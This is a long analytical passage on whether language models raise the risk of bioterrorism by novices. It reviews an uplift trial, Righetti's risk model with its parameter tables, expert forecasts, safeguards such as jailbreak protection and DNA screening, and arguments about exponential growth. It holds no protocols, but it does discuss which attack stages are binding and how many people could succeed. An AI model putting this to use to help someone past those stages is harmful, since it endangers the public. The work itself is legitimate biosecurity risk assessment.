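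YouTube's popularity among the participants may help to explain the result with cells. A video can show how healthy cells look or how an experienced person holds an instrument, which is hard to convey in text. Before language models existed in their present form, Revill and Jefferson argued that information and communications technology was partly eroding some aspects of tacit knowledge. If they were right, some of the weakening of tacit knowledge as a barrier adds to the total risk but belongs in the baseline, not in the marginal risk from language models.

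Brent and McKelvey drew on the case of a Norwegian ultranationalist who taught himself complex chemical syntheses and built an explosive, and on past efforts to document how scientists produce viruses. They used this evidence to identify what a person needs to succeed at a technical project, and argued that language models can put these things into words. They then questioned three models from 2024 about recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA. They judged the guidance accurate and concluded that models could already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons.

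The Norwegian case shows that one determined person can teach himself dangerous technical work. But people remember it because he succeeded, so we can't infer from it how many others tried something similar and gave up. It also concerns chemistry, and living material can fail in ways that chemicals do not. Nobody had to carry out the advice from the conversations with models. Active Site's participants had newer models than the ones Brent and McKelvey tested, with the safety classifiers off, and about 95% did not complete the core sequence. A motivated attacker with more time might do better, but the trial still gives reason to doubt that accurate answers to an expert's questions are enough for a novice.

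Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley bases her defence of the barrier more on organisation than on manual skill. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, she stresses that a weapons programme has to integrate the stages of development and build a lasting system of people and equipment. One example is the Soviet plant that needed five years to reproduce a weapon. As George Mason University (2024) summarises her view, even thorough knowledge of the civilian uses of biological agents does not easily carry over to weapons. New tools, including AI, create problems that require new expertise to solve.

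She and SecureBio are partly discussing different projects. Her main examples are state programmes that needed large quantities of a reliable weapon, while SecureBio is concerned with a person who needs to make something dangerous only once. A self-spreading agent could in principle make large-scale production unnecessary, so the history of state programmes may overstate the difficulty for that person. But the same history gives reason to doubt that someone who can do each task separately can also do them all in order. Active Site's trial can't settle this, because participants did each task separately.

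Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also observes in *Bio hazards* that people who need a model's help won't know when its advice is bad, and this does apply to lone novices. The DNA task supports her point, since many people went to the bench with the wrong pieces. But how much this matters depends on how often the models are wrong. A user needs considerable expertise to benefit from advice that is wrong half the time, but can usually succeed without understanding the advice if it is wrong only one time in a hundred. The results from *BenchBench-Cloning* suggest that, for complete laboratory plans, models in late 2026 were still much closer to being wrong half the time.

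Physical skill is a more lasting obstacle. Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that delicate procedures require muscle memory and sense memory, which people acquire through hands-on mentoring. Better text can't replace practice, though a model that monitored someone's work and corrected mistakes might shorten it. The red-button errors at Los Alamos show that an earlier model gave such help unreliably, but they are weak evidence about models released since. Hong and colleagues suggest that augmented reality, which displays instructions over a person's view of the bench, could make models more useful to novices.

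### Newer models and more skilled users

As of early December 2026, no group seems to have published a randomised laboratory trial with 2026 models. The nearest thing to newer evidence is the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which the British government's AI Security Institute published in December 2025. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, the institute found that non-experts with models were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus as people with only the internet. The institute also said its internal studies found that novices with models can succeed at hard laboratory tasks.

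The fivefold figure is larger than any in Active Site's trial, but it concerns writing a protocol, not completing the work. Interpreting it also requires the underlying success rates. The finding that novices can succeed is evidence that such tasks are not beyond them, but it does not measure uplift, because some novices in Active Site's control group also succeeded.

No laboratory trials with experts seem to have been made public either. A 2026 survey by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, reported in Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, found that researchers use AI heavily but get less help from it with laboratory work than with other work. The survey did not measure uplift, and most of the respondents' work has little in common with an attack.

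The METR post argues that researchers should start piloting trials with experts now, because such trials will be much harder to run. Experts are hard to recruit, and success is harder to define for new work than for an established procedure. Research on more dangerous questions would also need closer oversight.

A repeat of the novice trial would be easier, and Active Site has said it intends to repeat and refine its method. Judging by the recount by Rodriguez and colleagues, if newer models have fixed only the planning errors, success among people with models should rise noticeably on the DNA task and stay about the same on the cell task. A trial would need roughly 120 people in each group, about 50% more than Active Site had in 2025, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 18% to 32% on the DNA task.

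## From a trial result to an estimate of risk

A trial of that size might show whether newer models help novices assemble DNA, but not how many epidemics to expect. Uplift is measured among people who attempt a task, while risk also depends on how many people try, whether anyone stops them, and how much harm follows if nobody does. If no one wanted to cause an epidemic, a model that turned every novice into a capable virologist would not raise the risk of a deliberate one.

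Engineers face a similar problem with nuclear reactors. Serious accidents are too rare for engineers to estimate their probability from past cases, so they usually break an accident into smaller events, estimate the probability of each, and combine the estimates. American regulators first did this on a large scale in 1975 (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, 2026). *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), published by the non-profit research organisation GovAI, is one of the few attempts to do the same for AI and biology. It estimates how much the risk of an epidemic would rise if an uplift trial produced a particular result.

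### Six quantities multiplied together

The model covers only attacks in which a "lone wolf" makes and releases a virus. The term includes groups of up to five people, as long as no state or terrorist organisation directs them. An epidemic counts if it kills more than 10,000 people within three years. The model excludes states, larger groups and agents that do not spread from person to person, so Righetti suggests treating the result as a lower bound on the biological risk from AI.

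The formula is

expected deaths per year = A × L × O × R × E × D,

where

- A is the number of people with enough money to equip a laboratory,
- L is the share of them who could make a known virus about as complex as influenza in a working laboratory,
- O is the share of those who would also get past practical obstacles, such as the screening of DNA orders and detection by the police,
- R is the share of those who would try in a given year, which means putting in at least a month of effort,
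- E is the chance that a release starts an epidemic, and
- D is the number of deaths if it does.

Expected deaths are an average over many possible years. A 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an epidemic that kills a million people comes to 1,000 expected deaths a year, although in almost every year nobody would die.

Righetti estimates the first four quantities separately for biologists with laboratory doctorates, people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics ("science graduates" below), and everyone else. The table gives the central values. Where an entry has two figures, the second is the value with AI in the main scenario.

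| Quantity | Biologists with doctorates | Science graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| L, able to make the virus | 20%, then 40% | 1%, then 11% | 0.1%, then 1% |
| O, get past the obstacles | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| R, try in a given year | 0.3 per million | 0.03, then 0.06 per million | 0.01, then 0.02 per million |
| E, release starts an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% |
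| D, deaths in an epidemic | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |

O is the share who succeed, although Righetti's summary tables mistakenly describe it as the share who "would still be caught or otherwise stopped". In the section that derives the figures, Righetti calls them success rates and gives biologists the higher rate because their profession offers a more plausible reason for the work. Reading O as the share who fail would also imply that about 306,000 people could currently carry out such a project, more than three times the model's figure.

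The value of O for the two less trained groups is also inconsistent, appearing as 26% in the detailed tables, 33% in the summary and 50% in the text. Using 50% would make the increase in risk in the main scenario about tenfold instead of sevenfold.

### Working through the main scenario

In the main scenario, AI passes two tests. In a laboratory trial, models raise the share of science graduates who can make the virus by 10 percentage points. In a planning trial, graduates with models write attack plans that a panel of security specialists rates as satisfactory, with an average score of 7 out of 9. Teams with only the internet scored about 3.5 in RAND's 2023 trial. The scenario assumes that developers and governments add no new safeguards.

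In the baseline calculation, 20% of the 150,000 biologists with doctorates could make the virus, and 67% of those could get past the obstacles, which leaves about 20,000 people. If 0.3 in a million of them try each year, the chance of a capable attempt is about 0.6% a year. One release in five starts an epidemic, so this group adds about 0.12 percentage points to the annual chance of an epidemic. The next table repeats the calculation for each group and compares the totals with the model's published results.

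| Group | Able people, baseline | Able people, with AI | Yearly chance of epidemic, baseline | Yearly chance of epidemic, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists with doctorates | 20,000 | 40,000 | 0.12% | 0.24% |
| Science graduates | 52,000 | 572,000 | 0.03% | 0.69% |
| Others | 52,000 | 520,000 | 0.01% | 0.21% |
| Total from central values | 124,000 | 1.13 million | 0.16% | 1.14% |
| Published medians | 89,000 | 981,000 | 0.15% | 1.05% |

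The last two rows differ because the published results come from a simulation. A computer drew a random value for each quantity from its range of plausible values, multiplied the values together, and repeated this 100,000 times. The published figure is the median of the results. At baseline, 90% of the simulated chances of an epidemic lay between 0.02% and 1.4% a year, compared with 0.15% to 12.75% with AI.

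The gap is widest for deaths, where the central values give about 4,100 expected deaths a year at baseline and 28,000 with AI, while the published medians are 2,000 and 14,000. Most of this gap comes from D, which ranges from 100,000 to 10 million. A skewed distribution with that range has a median of about 1 million but a mean near 2.7 million. The table of central values uses a value close to the mean, while the published figures are medians from the simulation.

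This matters when comparing the risk with other dangers, because expected deaths are a mean. Righetti puts the increase at 12,000 deaths a year and values it at about $100 billion, using a US government agency's figure for the value of a life. If the simulated results are roughly lognormal, as most of the inputs are, the mean is about four times the median. The increase in expected deaths would then be closer to 50,000 a year, most of it from a small chance of a very bad epidemic.

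### Why the risk grows less than the number of able people

On the published medians, the number of people who could carry out the project grows elevenfold, but the chance of an epidemic grows only sevenfold, because in the model the newly able people are much less likely to try. Biologists with doctorates make up about 16% of the able people at baseline, but they account for three-quarters of the risk because their rate of trying is ten times that of science graduates. Their number only doubles in the scenario. Nearly all the growth is among graduates and others, whose rates of trying are much lower even after the model doubles them.

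Righetti gives biologists the higher rate of attempts because they are more aware that such an attack is possible and more likely to expect success. Amodei takes almost the opposite view, that people with the ability usually have too much to lose. Among the specialists and forecasters who reviewed the model, four thought that technical training makes people less likely to turn to such violence, and two argued the opposite. If everyone attempted attacks at the same rate, and AI did not change that rate, the risk would grow in proportion to the number of people able to carry one out, or about ninefold on the central values.

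The results below come from starting at the central values and making the changes one at a time, which separates what a laboratory trial would have measured from what the scenario adds.

| Change, added to those above it | Yearly chance of epidemic |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.16% |
| Graduates' laboratory success rises from 1% to 11% | 0.47% |
| Laboratory success also rises in the other two groups | 0.69% |
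| Graduates and others become twice as likely to try | 1.14% |

The trial result alone triples the estimated risk. Nearly half of the total increase comes from the assumption in the last row that more people will try once they know AI makes success more likely. That is plausible, but uplift trials do not measure it. One reviewer considered raising the attempt rates but decided it would be too speculative.

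The planning trial has no visible effect, since O stays the same in every row. Righetti assumes that two changes roughly cancel. Models would help people with the practical obstacles, but the people who reach those obstacles would be less capable on average. Today, a graduate who succeeds in the laboratory is probably unusually able and determined, and so more likely to succeed at everything else. That no longer holds once a model has helped many ordinary graduates through the laboratory work. The assumption that the changes cancel is a judgement, and a trial that followed the same people through both planning and laboratory work could test part of it.

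A second scenario adds help with identifying a virus likely to cause a pandemic. The number of able people stays the same, but a release becomes more likely to spread and kills more people if it does. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises only a little further, to 1.3%, while expected deaths rise to 52,000. Expected deaths therefore depend a good deal on which ability a model supplies. A trial that counts how many novices complete a known procedure would not measure this kind of help.

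### The 2025 trial against the threshold

Active Site's laboratory trial is the closest thing to the study in the main scenario. Hong and colleagues report completion rates of 5.2% with models and 6.6% without, a difference of −1.4 percentage points. The 95% interval is −8.8 to +6.1 points by the usual approximation and −9.9 to +6.9 by a method better suited to small counts. Both intervals exclude a gain of 10 points, so on this outcome the models of mid-2025 fell short of the threshold.

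The two studies differ in several ways, however.

| Feature | Study that defines the threshold | Active Site's trial |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 100 people with science degrees | 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, half of them in biological subjects |
| Control group | Internet and models of 2023 | Internet without models |
| Task | One continuous project that produces a live virus | Three separate tasks with harmless materials |
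| Supplies | Participants buy their own with a budget | Organisers provide them |
| Time | Three months | Eight weeks |
| Models | The best of early 2026 | The best of mid-2025 |

Some of these differences strengthen the conclusion. Completing a continuous project is harder than completing its parts separately, so a model that adds no successes on the parts would probably not add 10 points on the whole project. The threshold is also stricter because it measures the gain over 2023 models rather than over the internet alone.

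Other differences between the trial and a real attempt weaken the inference that models add little risk. Models may help most with obtaining materials or joining the stages, which Active Site left out, and some participants might have finished with another month. The age of the models is probably the most serious limitation. The threshold study was to use models at least half a year newer, and several generations have followed. If newer models no longer make the planning errors that ruined so many attempts at the DNA task, the 2025 result may not apply to them.

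A gain below the 10-point threshold can still add risk. Righetti chose that figure to see what a gain of that size would do, and the risk does not jump there. On the central values, each extra percentage point of laboratory success among science graduates adds about 0.03 percentage points to the yearly chance of an epidemic. A gain of six points, which the trial cannot exclude, would by itself raise that chance from 0.16% to about 0.35%. Even a one-point gain would raise it by about a fifth, and a trial would need many thousands of participants to detect a gain that small.

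### What other forecasters expect

Six specialists and five superforecasters reviewed the model in the spring of 2025 and entered their own values. Righetti chose specialists who had published different views. Some individual ranges did not overlap, but the panel's median answers were close to Righetti's. The panel put the yearly chance of an epidemic at 0.1% at baseline and 0.6% in the main scenario, with expected deaths rising from 2,000 to 8,000 a year.

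The agreement is weaker support than it looks, because the reviewers had read the author's reasoning in a draft before giving their estimates. The specialists' estimates, taken separately, also showed a smaller effect. They expected the number of capable people to rise from 75,000 to 350,000, a proportional increase less than half that in the published model. They expected the chance of an epidemic to triple, from 0.2% to 0.6%.

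Respondents to a larger survey did not see the author's estimates. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled generalist forecasters about the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert said 0.3%. Respondents then considered 13 abilities that AI might acquire. The median expert's estimate rose to 1.5% on the assumption that AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test.

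Most of the experts expected the abilities in the survey to arrive between 2030 and 2040. But when the researchers arranged for virologists to take the test, they found that OpenAI's o3 had already matched the top team by April 2025. The respondents' forecasts were at least five years too late about a test score, which does not by itself establish that the yearly risk is already 1.5%.

There are reasons to be cautious about these estimates. Respondents who thought the ability was years away may have imagined a world in which AI had also advanced in many other ways. The experts also gave a slightly lower estimate, 1.25%, for a world in which AI enables half of all non-experts to make influenza virus than for one in which AI matches the best virologists on a test. Yet successful laboratory work is much stronger evidence of danger than a test score. The experts may have thought that a model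 as good as the best virologists would also help trained attackers, or people may find it hard to keep such estimates consistent across many hypothetical questions.

In the later survey by Parry and colleagues, 77 forecasters gave estimates after o3 had reached the top team's level but before they knew the result of Active Site's trial. Their median estimate for a similar outbreak in 2028 was still 0.3%. They were a different group, and some may not have known about o3's score, but their answers don't suggest that informed people raised their estimates fivefold in response to it.

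Active Site's result then changed the forecasters' estimates only slightly. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%. That seems a reasonable reaction to an imprecise trial of models that would be three years old by 2028. The forecasters also estimated the risk if a repeat in 2026 found that 25% of people with models succeeded, compared with 5% without them. Their median estimate was 0.7%, so a fivefold uplift in the laboratory only about doubled the estimated risk.

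| Source | Baseline | Condition | Estimate under the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 0.15% | Models add 10 points in the laboratory and help with planning | 1.05% |
| Reviewers of the model | 0.1% | The same | 0.6% |
| Williams and colleagues, experts | 0.3% | AI matches top virologists on a test | 1.5% |
| Williams and colleagues, experts | 0.3% | AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
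| Parry and colleagues | 0.3% | 25% succeed with models and 5% without | 0.7% |

The ratios in this table range from about two to seven, but the first two rows concern only deliberate attacks by lone wolves. Parry and colleagues also counted accidental releases, and any "human-caused" outbreak could come from a state or a large group. Help for novices would hardly change those risks, so including them raises the baseline and shrinks the ratio. The absolute increases in risk are easier to compare, and they range from 0.4 to 1.2 percentage points a year. That is fairly close agreement for a subject with so little data, but the estimates are not fully independent, because the surveys shared some organisers and Righetti used the survey of 46 experts when building the model.

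The experts also thought that safeguards could remove most of the added risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes two measures. Developers would keep the weights of their strongest models private and protect the models against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. Major economies would also require companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. With both measures in place, the median estimate for the world in which half of non-experts could make the virus fell from 1.25% to 0.4%, which removes about nine-tenths of the increase. Because the first measure requires private weights, the lower estimate doesn't apply to a world in which anyone can download an equally capable model.

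### Which quantities trials can inform

Righetti rates the public evidence as good for the number of people, which draws on records of degrees and wealth, and for the deaths in an epidemic, which draws on natural epidemics over several centuries. The evidence on O is middling. For example, in one database of attempts to obtain unconventional weapons, individuals seeking biological agents succeeded in 10 of 48 cases, but none of the cases closely resembles the project in the model. The evidence on L, R and E is poor.

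Laboratory trials bear directly on L, but applying their results to the risk model is not simple, because the organisers pay participants to keep coming. Would-be attackers can give up, and most of them probably would. Righetti estimates that of those who put in a month of work, 32% would continue for three months and 8% for a year. The baseline of 1% for science graduates allows for this dropout, but the scenario then adds the trial's full 10 percentage points without adjusting for it.

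If only the 32% who last three months gained those 10 points, L would rise by about three points instead of ten. That change alone would raise the yearly chance of an epidemic to 0.26% instead of 0.47%. This correction could be too large, because people who last longer than three months might gain more, and a helpful model might stop some people from giving up. Researchers could test the second possibility by letting trial participants leave without losing money and recording who stays.

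Planning trials can give only partial evidence about O. They can show whether a panel thinks a plan would work, and the two panels in Amazon's trial differed more than threefold on a similar question. Testing the defences directly would give firmer evidence, for instance by checking under controlled conditions how well DNA companies screen orders.

A trial of novices can provide little evidence about E, which depends on biology and on the public response. The 20% estimate is based largely on private conversations with experts, and Righetti withholds much of the reasoning because it is sensitive. The 46 experts surveyed split into two camps on whether anyone already knows of a suitable virus, so few of them held a view close to the median.

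R, the rate of attempts, relies most on judgement. Righetti looked for comparable events. Past attempts with unconventional weapons suggest about 0.01 attempts per million science graduates a year, and publicly known plots against American presidents suggest an upper figure of about 0.1 per million for people in general. The survey respondents gave rates up to a thousand times higher, some of which Righetti attributes to misreading the question. Public records also omit plots that police stopped quietly or that people abandoned. The United States has had about eight known incidents involving the poison ricin this century, or one every three years, but some specialists believed that more than ten people a year intend such an attack.

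For biologists with doctorates, the plausible range for R runs from 0.03 to 3 per million. This hundredfold range is much larger than the sevenfold effect of the AI scenario. An error that affects every group equally does not change the ratio. If all the rates are ten times too high, the corrected risk still rises sevenfold, from 0.016% to 0.11% a year, but the number of additional deaths falls by nine-tenths. The model is therefore a better guide to how much AI would multiply the risk than to how large the risk would be, and a decision about costly safeguards depends on both.

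Jackson and colleagues, drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, report that the field has no agreed standard for models of this kind and that it is difficult to get well-calibrated estimates from specialists. Surveying more specialists would do little to correct a mistake that most of them share. Security agencies may hold records of foiled and abandoned plots, and even a rough count of those plots could narrow the range for R more than another survey would.

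## The growth assumptions behind a claim of exponential risk

Righetti's model compares the yearly risk of an epidemic before and after AI gains certain abilities, but it does not describe how the risk gets from one level to the other. A rise from 0.15% to 1.05% a year could come from ten years of exponential growth at about 21% a year, or from a single jump when one release suddenly made a crucial task easy.

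### Shapes of growth

A risk that starts at R₀ reaches R₀(1 + g)ᵗ after t years if it grows by a constant percentage g each year (exponential growth), or R₀ + at if it grows by a constant amount a each year (linear growth). An S-curve rises almost exponentially at first, then slows and levels off at a ceiling. The table uses invented figures, in chances per million a year.

| Shape | Definition | Start | 2 years | 4 years | 6 years | 8 years |
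|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | Same percentage every year (here 100%) | 10 | 40 | 160 | 640 | 2,560 |
| Linear | Same amount every year (here 20) | 10 | 50 | 90 | 130 | 170 |
| Flat | No change | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| S-curve | Near-exponential, then slower, up to a ceiling (here 330) | 10 | 37 | 110 | 220 | 293 |
| Sudden step | One jump between two flat periods | 10 | 10 | 10 | 300 | 300 |

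Risk is similar after two years under exponential, linear and S-shaped growth, but after eight years it is 15 times as high under exponential growth as under linear growth.

Exponential growth can be slow (at 1% a year, a risk takes 70 years to double), and a thirtyfold jump in one day isn't exponential, but people often use the word loosely to mean "fast". The forum post *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, for example, describes "an exponential increase in our power to inflict cruelty and destruction" without giving a rate or a measurable quantity.

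In *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, Halstead writes that the ability to make viruses is becoming exponentially more accessible even without AI, and points out that the price of gene synthesis fell by a factor of 1,000 between 2000 and 2016. If the fall was steady, the price halved about every 19 months. However, price is only one part of accessibility. The fall also came before today's language models, so it belongs in the baseline.

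A step or an S-curve describes how risk changes as models cross capability thresholds better than steady growth does. For example, the experts surveyed by Williams and colleagues expected risk to rise fivefold if AI matched top virologists, which is a single step and implies no growth rate. The step would probably be less abrupt in practice, because people differ in how much help they need. A model good enough to help a biology graduate would arrive before one good enough to help someone with no training, and many small steps at different times add up to an S-curve.

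### The argument in five premises

Public warnings rarely spell out why the risk should grow exponentially. A full version of the argument has five premises.

1. The capability of models grows exponentially.
2. Capability turns into uplift at a steady rate, so that each doubling of capability multiplies people's success by the same factor.
3. The uplift falls on a binding step.
4. The number of people who would try grows in proportion to the number who could succeed.
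5. Defences do not keep pace.

If all five are true, the conclusion follows, because Righetti's formula gives the chance of an epidemic as a product, and the growth factors of its parts multiply too. For example, if the share of people who can do the laboratory work grows by 50% a year, the share who get past the defences falls by 20% a year, and nothing else changes, the risk grows by a factor of 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2, or 20% a year, for as long as both rates hold.

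If any one premise is false, the conclusion no longer follows, even if the other four are true.

| What happens instead | Effect on the added risk |
|---|---|
| Capability levels off | Levels off too |
| Each doubling of capability adds a fixed number of percentage points to success | Rises linearly |
| Models help only with stages that most people already pass | Rises slightly, then stays flat |
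| The same few people would try, and they are already able | Stays flat |
| Defences halve attackers' success each time AI doubles it | Stays flat |

The risk could still be unacceptable if it rose linearly or in a single step. The premises also leave out growth in the harm from each attack. In *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, Sandbrink (2023) distinguishes language models, which could increase the number of people capable of an attack, from specialised biological design tools, which could raise the maximum harm an attack can do. A claim that deaths per attack will rise exponentially would therefore need a separate argument, mostly about biological design tools.

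### Does capability grow exponentially?

The usual evidence for exponential growth is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. According to a review of METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the horizon was two seconds for GPT-2 (2019) and nearly two hours for o3 (April 2025). METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

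The growth rate has not been constant. Doubling every seven months means growth of about 3.3 times a year, but the forum post *METR time horizons now 10x year* estimates that growth since 2024 has been about tenfold a year and predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027. Any extrapolation depends heavily on the rate chosen. Over three years, the slower rate gives a 36-fold increase and the faster rate gives a 1,000-fold increase.

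Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, doubt that the growth is exponential even in the short term. They fitted an S-curve to METR's data and found that its midpoint, after which growth slows, had already passed in June 2025. Their curve's average squared error was less than a tenth of that of METR's exponential. But this comparison favours the S-curve, because METR fitted its line to the logarithms of the horizons, while Ge and colleagues measured errors in the horizons themselves, which gives the newest models the most weight. They acknowledge that the two fits are not directly comparable.

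Later models have also outperformed their curve. An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at the midpoint, and the best models of mid-2025 had horizons of about two hours, so the ceiling would be roughly four hours. By late 2026, models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

Their theoretical point has held up better. They treat capability as a product of several technologies, such as basic training and later training that teaches models to reason, each with its own S-curve. They prove that this product can keep growing rapidly while new technologies take over from old ones. The growth rate falls each time a technology matures, and it drops almost to zero once the last one does. On this view, past exponential growth is a reason to expect more only if new breakthroughs keep arriving.

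A model that can finish tasks three times as long isn't necessarily three times as good at anything else. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) still treats the seven-month doubling of the horizon as evidence that AI systems are becoming "over three times more capable each year", and projects systems about 5,000 times as capable as GPT-4 by 2030. METR's tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, so rapid growth on them is only indirect evidence about help with laboratory work.

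### From capability to success

A success rate cannot pass 100%, so it cannot grow exponentially for long. METR's own formula shows how the growth slows. It relates a model's horizon h to its success on a task that takes a person time t:

odds of success = (h / t)ᵝ,

where β describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose that β is 1, the horizon starts at ten hours and doubles every seven months, and the task takes 160 hours.

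| Months | Horizon | Success on the 160-hour task | Relative increase over 14 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 hours | 6% | – |
| 14 | 40 hours | 20% | 240% |
| 28 | 160 hours | 50% | 150% |
| 42 | 640 hours | 80% | 60% |
| 56 | 2,560 hours | 94% | 18% |

The horizon quadruples in every row, but success on the task follows an S-curve. A person working with the model also can't exceed 100% success, and may reach that limit later or level off below it, as with the novices who scored worse than the models they were using.

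The possible length of the near-exponential phase depends on the initial success rate. Based on Righetti's baseline figures, help in the laboratory could raise the success rate at most fivefold for biologists with doctorates, a hundredfold for science graduates and a thousandfold for everyone else.

If models brought all three groups to 100% and changed nothing else, the world could expect about 0.14 epidemics a year on the central values, or one every seven years. That is almost 90 times the baseline. If the risk doubled every year, it would reach this ceiling in between six and seven years. The growth would have to stop there, but the ceiling is too high for that to be reassuring.

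### Help at the binding step

The same limit applies to each stage of an attack. If people pass a stage without help with probability p, perfect help there can multiply the overall chance of success by at most 1/p. A model that keeps improving at an easy stage therefore soon stops adding to the risk, so the blocker principle in *Propaganda or Science* matters for the growth of the risk as well as its size.

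Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, model an attack as a whole chain of steps. Attackers differ in power, meaning resources and ability, and there are many weak ones and a few strong ones. An attacker's chance of passing each step is an S-shaped function of power. When the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one limits attackers most. When the chain is long, an attack is more likely to come from a powerful group, even though weak attackers are far more numerous. As the chain gets shorter, weak attackers quickly become the more likely source.

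An invented example shows why. A million weak attackers each have a 10% chance of passing each step, and 100 strong attackers each have a 90% chance. The table gives the expected number of successes if every attacker tries once.

| Steps in the chain | Weak attackers | Strong attackers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 53 | 54 |
| 5 | 10 | 59 | 69 |
| 4 | 100 | 66 | 166 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 73 | 1,073 |

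The total rises by only about a quarter when the first step disappears, but it multiplies by more than six when the third does. An observer who had seen only the first change might conclude that easier technology makes little difference. A nearly flat record is therefore weak evidence about what happens when one of the last remaining steps disappears.

Michael Montague of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security argues in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology* (2023) that the main barrier to developing a new biological agent will remain. One late stage of development, on this account, is tens of thousands, or even tens of millions, of times harder than the stages before it. At that stage the developer has to find out how the agent would behave in the outside world, which requires real-world data that neither better biotechnology nor a more intelligent AI can supply. If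 this is right, a lone attacker would still fail even if AI made all the earlier stages trivial.

Those multiples are Montague's judgement, and nobody has measured them. The argument also covers only new agents. For known ones, Montague relies on existing vaccines, tests and experience to limit the damage. That is a reasonable argument against a known agent causing a global catastrophe, but Righetti's model covers a known virus and counts any epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths.

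### Ord's argument about the pool of capable people

The premise about the number of people who would try is older than language models. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, applied it to biotechnology in a conversation published as *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020). Ord observed that students can soon do work that once took a Nobel-level scientist. He thought the delay was about a year for the gene-editing tool CRISPR and for gene drives, which spread a genetic change through a wild population. As techniques spread, the pool of people who can use them grows "thousands or millions of times larger", and the chance that it includes someone who wants to kill everyone grows too.

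Ord thought such people were perhaps the least likely source of a catastrophe at the time, because they had the least power, but expected them to account for more of the risk than states over the next century. Ord put the chance that an engineered pandemic would cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation) during that century at one in 30.

The mathematics of the pool is simple. If a share m of people have the motive, and motive is unrelated to ability, the chance that a pool of N capable people contains at least one of them is about

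1 − e^(−mN).

If one person in ten million has the motive, the chance that a pool includes at least one such person is 0.01% for 1,000 people and 9.5% for a million. A pool of 100 million would contain about ten such people, so it is practically certain to include at least one.

Ord's multiples are possible for some techniques but not for others. If ten scientists can use a new method today and ten million students can use it later, the pool has grown a millionfold. But Righetti estimates that about 89,000 people could already carry out the project in the model, and a millionfold increase from there would exceed the world's population. If the pool is limited to the roughly 220 million people who could afford the equipment, it can grow at most about 2,500-fold. Large multiples also don't imply fast growth, since a thousandfold increase over a century is about 7% a year.

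Whether the pool of capable attackers grows exponentially depends on how ability is distributed. Sandberg and Nelson assume that attackers' power follows a power law. Under the simplest power law, each halving of the power needed for an attack doubles the number of people who have enough. If the requirement halves at regular intervals, the pool grows exponentially until it includes everyone. But if ability follows a bell curve and the requirement falls in equal steps, the growth rate falls from the start. When the required ability drops from four standard deviations above the average to three, the pool grows 43-fold. The next three steps multiply it by 17, 7 and 3.

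The assumption that motive is unrelated to ability is also doubtful. In Amodei's version of the argument, quoted in Gizmodo's *Anthropic CEO worries humanity may not be mature enough for advanced AI*, AI raises a disturbed loner "to the capability level of the PhD virologist". If such loners are more likely to attack than virologists are, the risk grows faster than the pool of capable people. But Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Amodei conceding that many terrorists seem to be fairly well educated. To the extent that this is true, some people already have both the motive and much of the ability, so help from AI adds less to the risk.

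Much turns on why biological attacks have been so rare. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, a forum post, attributes this mostly to technical limits and holds that many people and groups would be motivated if the means were widely available. David Manheim, who founded a non-profit concerned with long-term risks, told Transformer that most people simply don't want to commit terrorism. If technical limits are the main reason, wider access could produce many more attempts. If lack of motive is, the number of attempts levels off once the few who want to attack are able to, and adding another hundred million capable people changes little. (Both explanations could be partly true, since people may never seriously consider a plan that looks impossible.)

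### Thorstad's reply

In *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2023) criticizes the chapter on biological risk in Ord's book *The Precipice*. Ord points out that a few groups have wanted mass destruction, gives the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo as the best example, and asks what happens when the number of people able to cause it grows large enough to include such a group. Thorstad replies that "questions are not arguments". In his view, Ord needed to show that the spread of biotechnology will soon give these groups the means to cause an existential catastrophe, but offered only evidence that some of them have the motive. Thorstad also disputes this evidence, and denies that Aum Shinrikyo sought to destroy humanity.

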